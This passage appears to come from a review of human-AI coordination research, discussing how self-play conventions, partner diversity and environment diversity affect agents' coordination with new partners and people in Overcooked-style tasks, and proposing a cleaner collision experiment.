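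*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence that conventions matter too. In its simplest task, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied group of partners. If each self-play agent had picked its convention by chance, two that had not trained together would agree about half the time, which is similar to the observed result but may be a coincidence.

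The partners trained for Overcooked differed in a similar way. In the same situation, holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to move left and others to move up and use the pot. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the two actions were equally good, so this shows that separate training runs produce different habits, but not that those habits determine which of two equally good actions a model takes.

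In a study with 73 people and two kitchens, the agent that had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens scored highest of six agents, and people rated it the most adaptable. During training, it also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some prediction of the partner's next action. Removing this prediction task reduced its performance with unfamiliar artificial partners.

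Collisions measure the effect of a mismatched guess more directly than the number of soups delivered. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports collisions per delivery between agents and real people, and finds that its method, which trains agents with a variety of imperfect partners, reduced them. But collisions can result from clumsiness as well as mismatched conventions. To separate the two, a researcher could repeatedly put the same person at the same fork in the corridor, with both routes equally long, and change only which way the partner appears to be heading.
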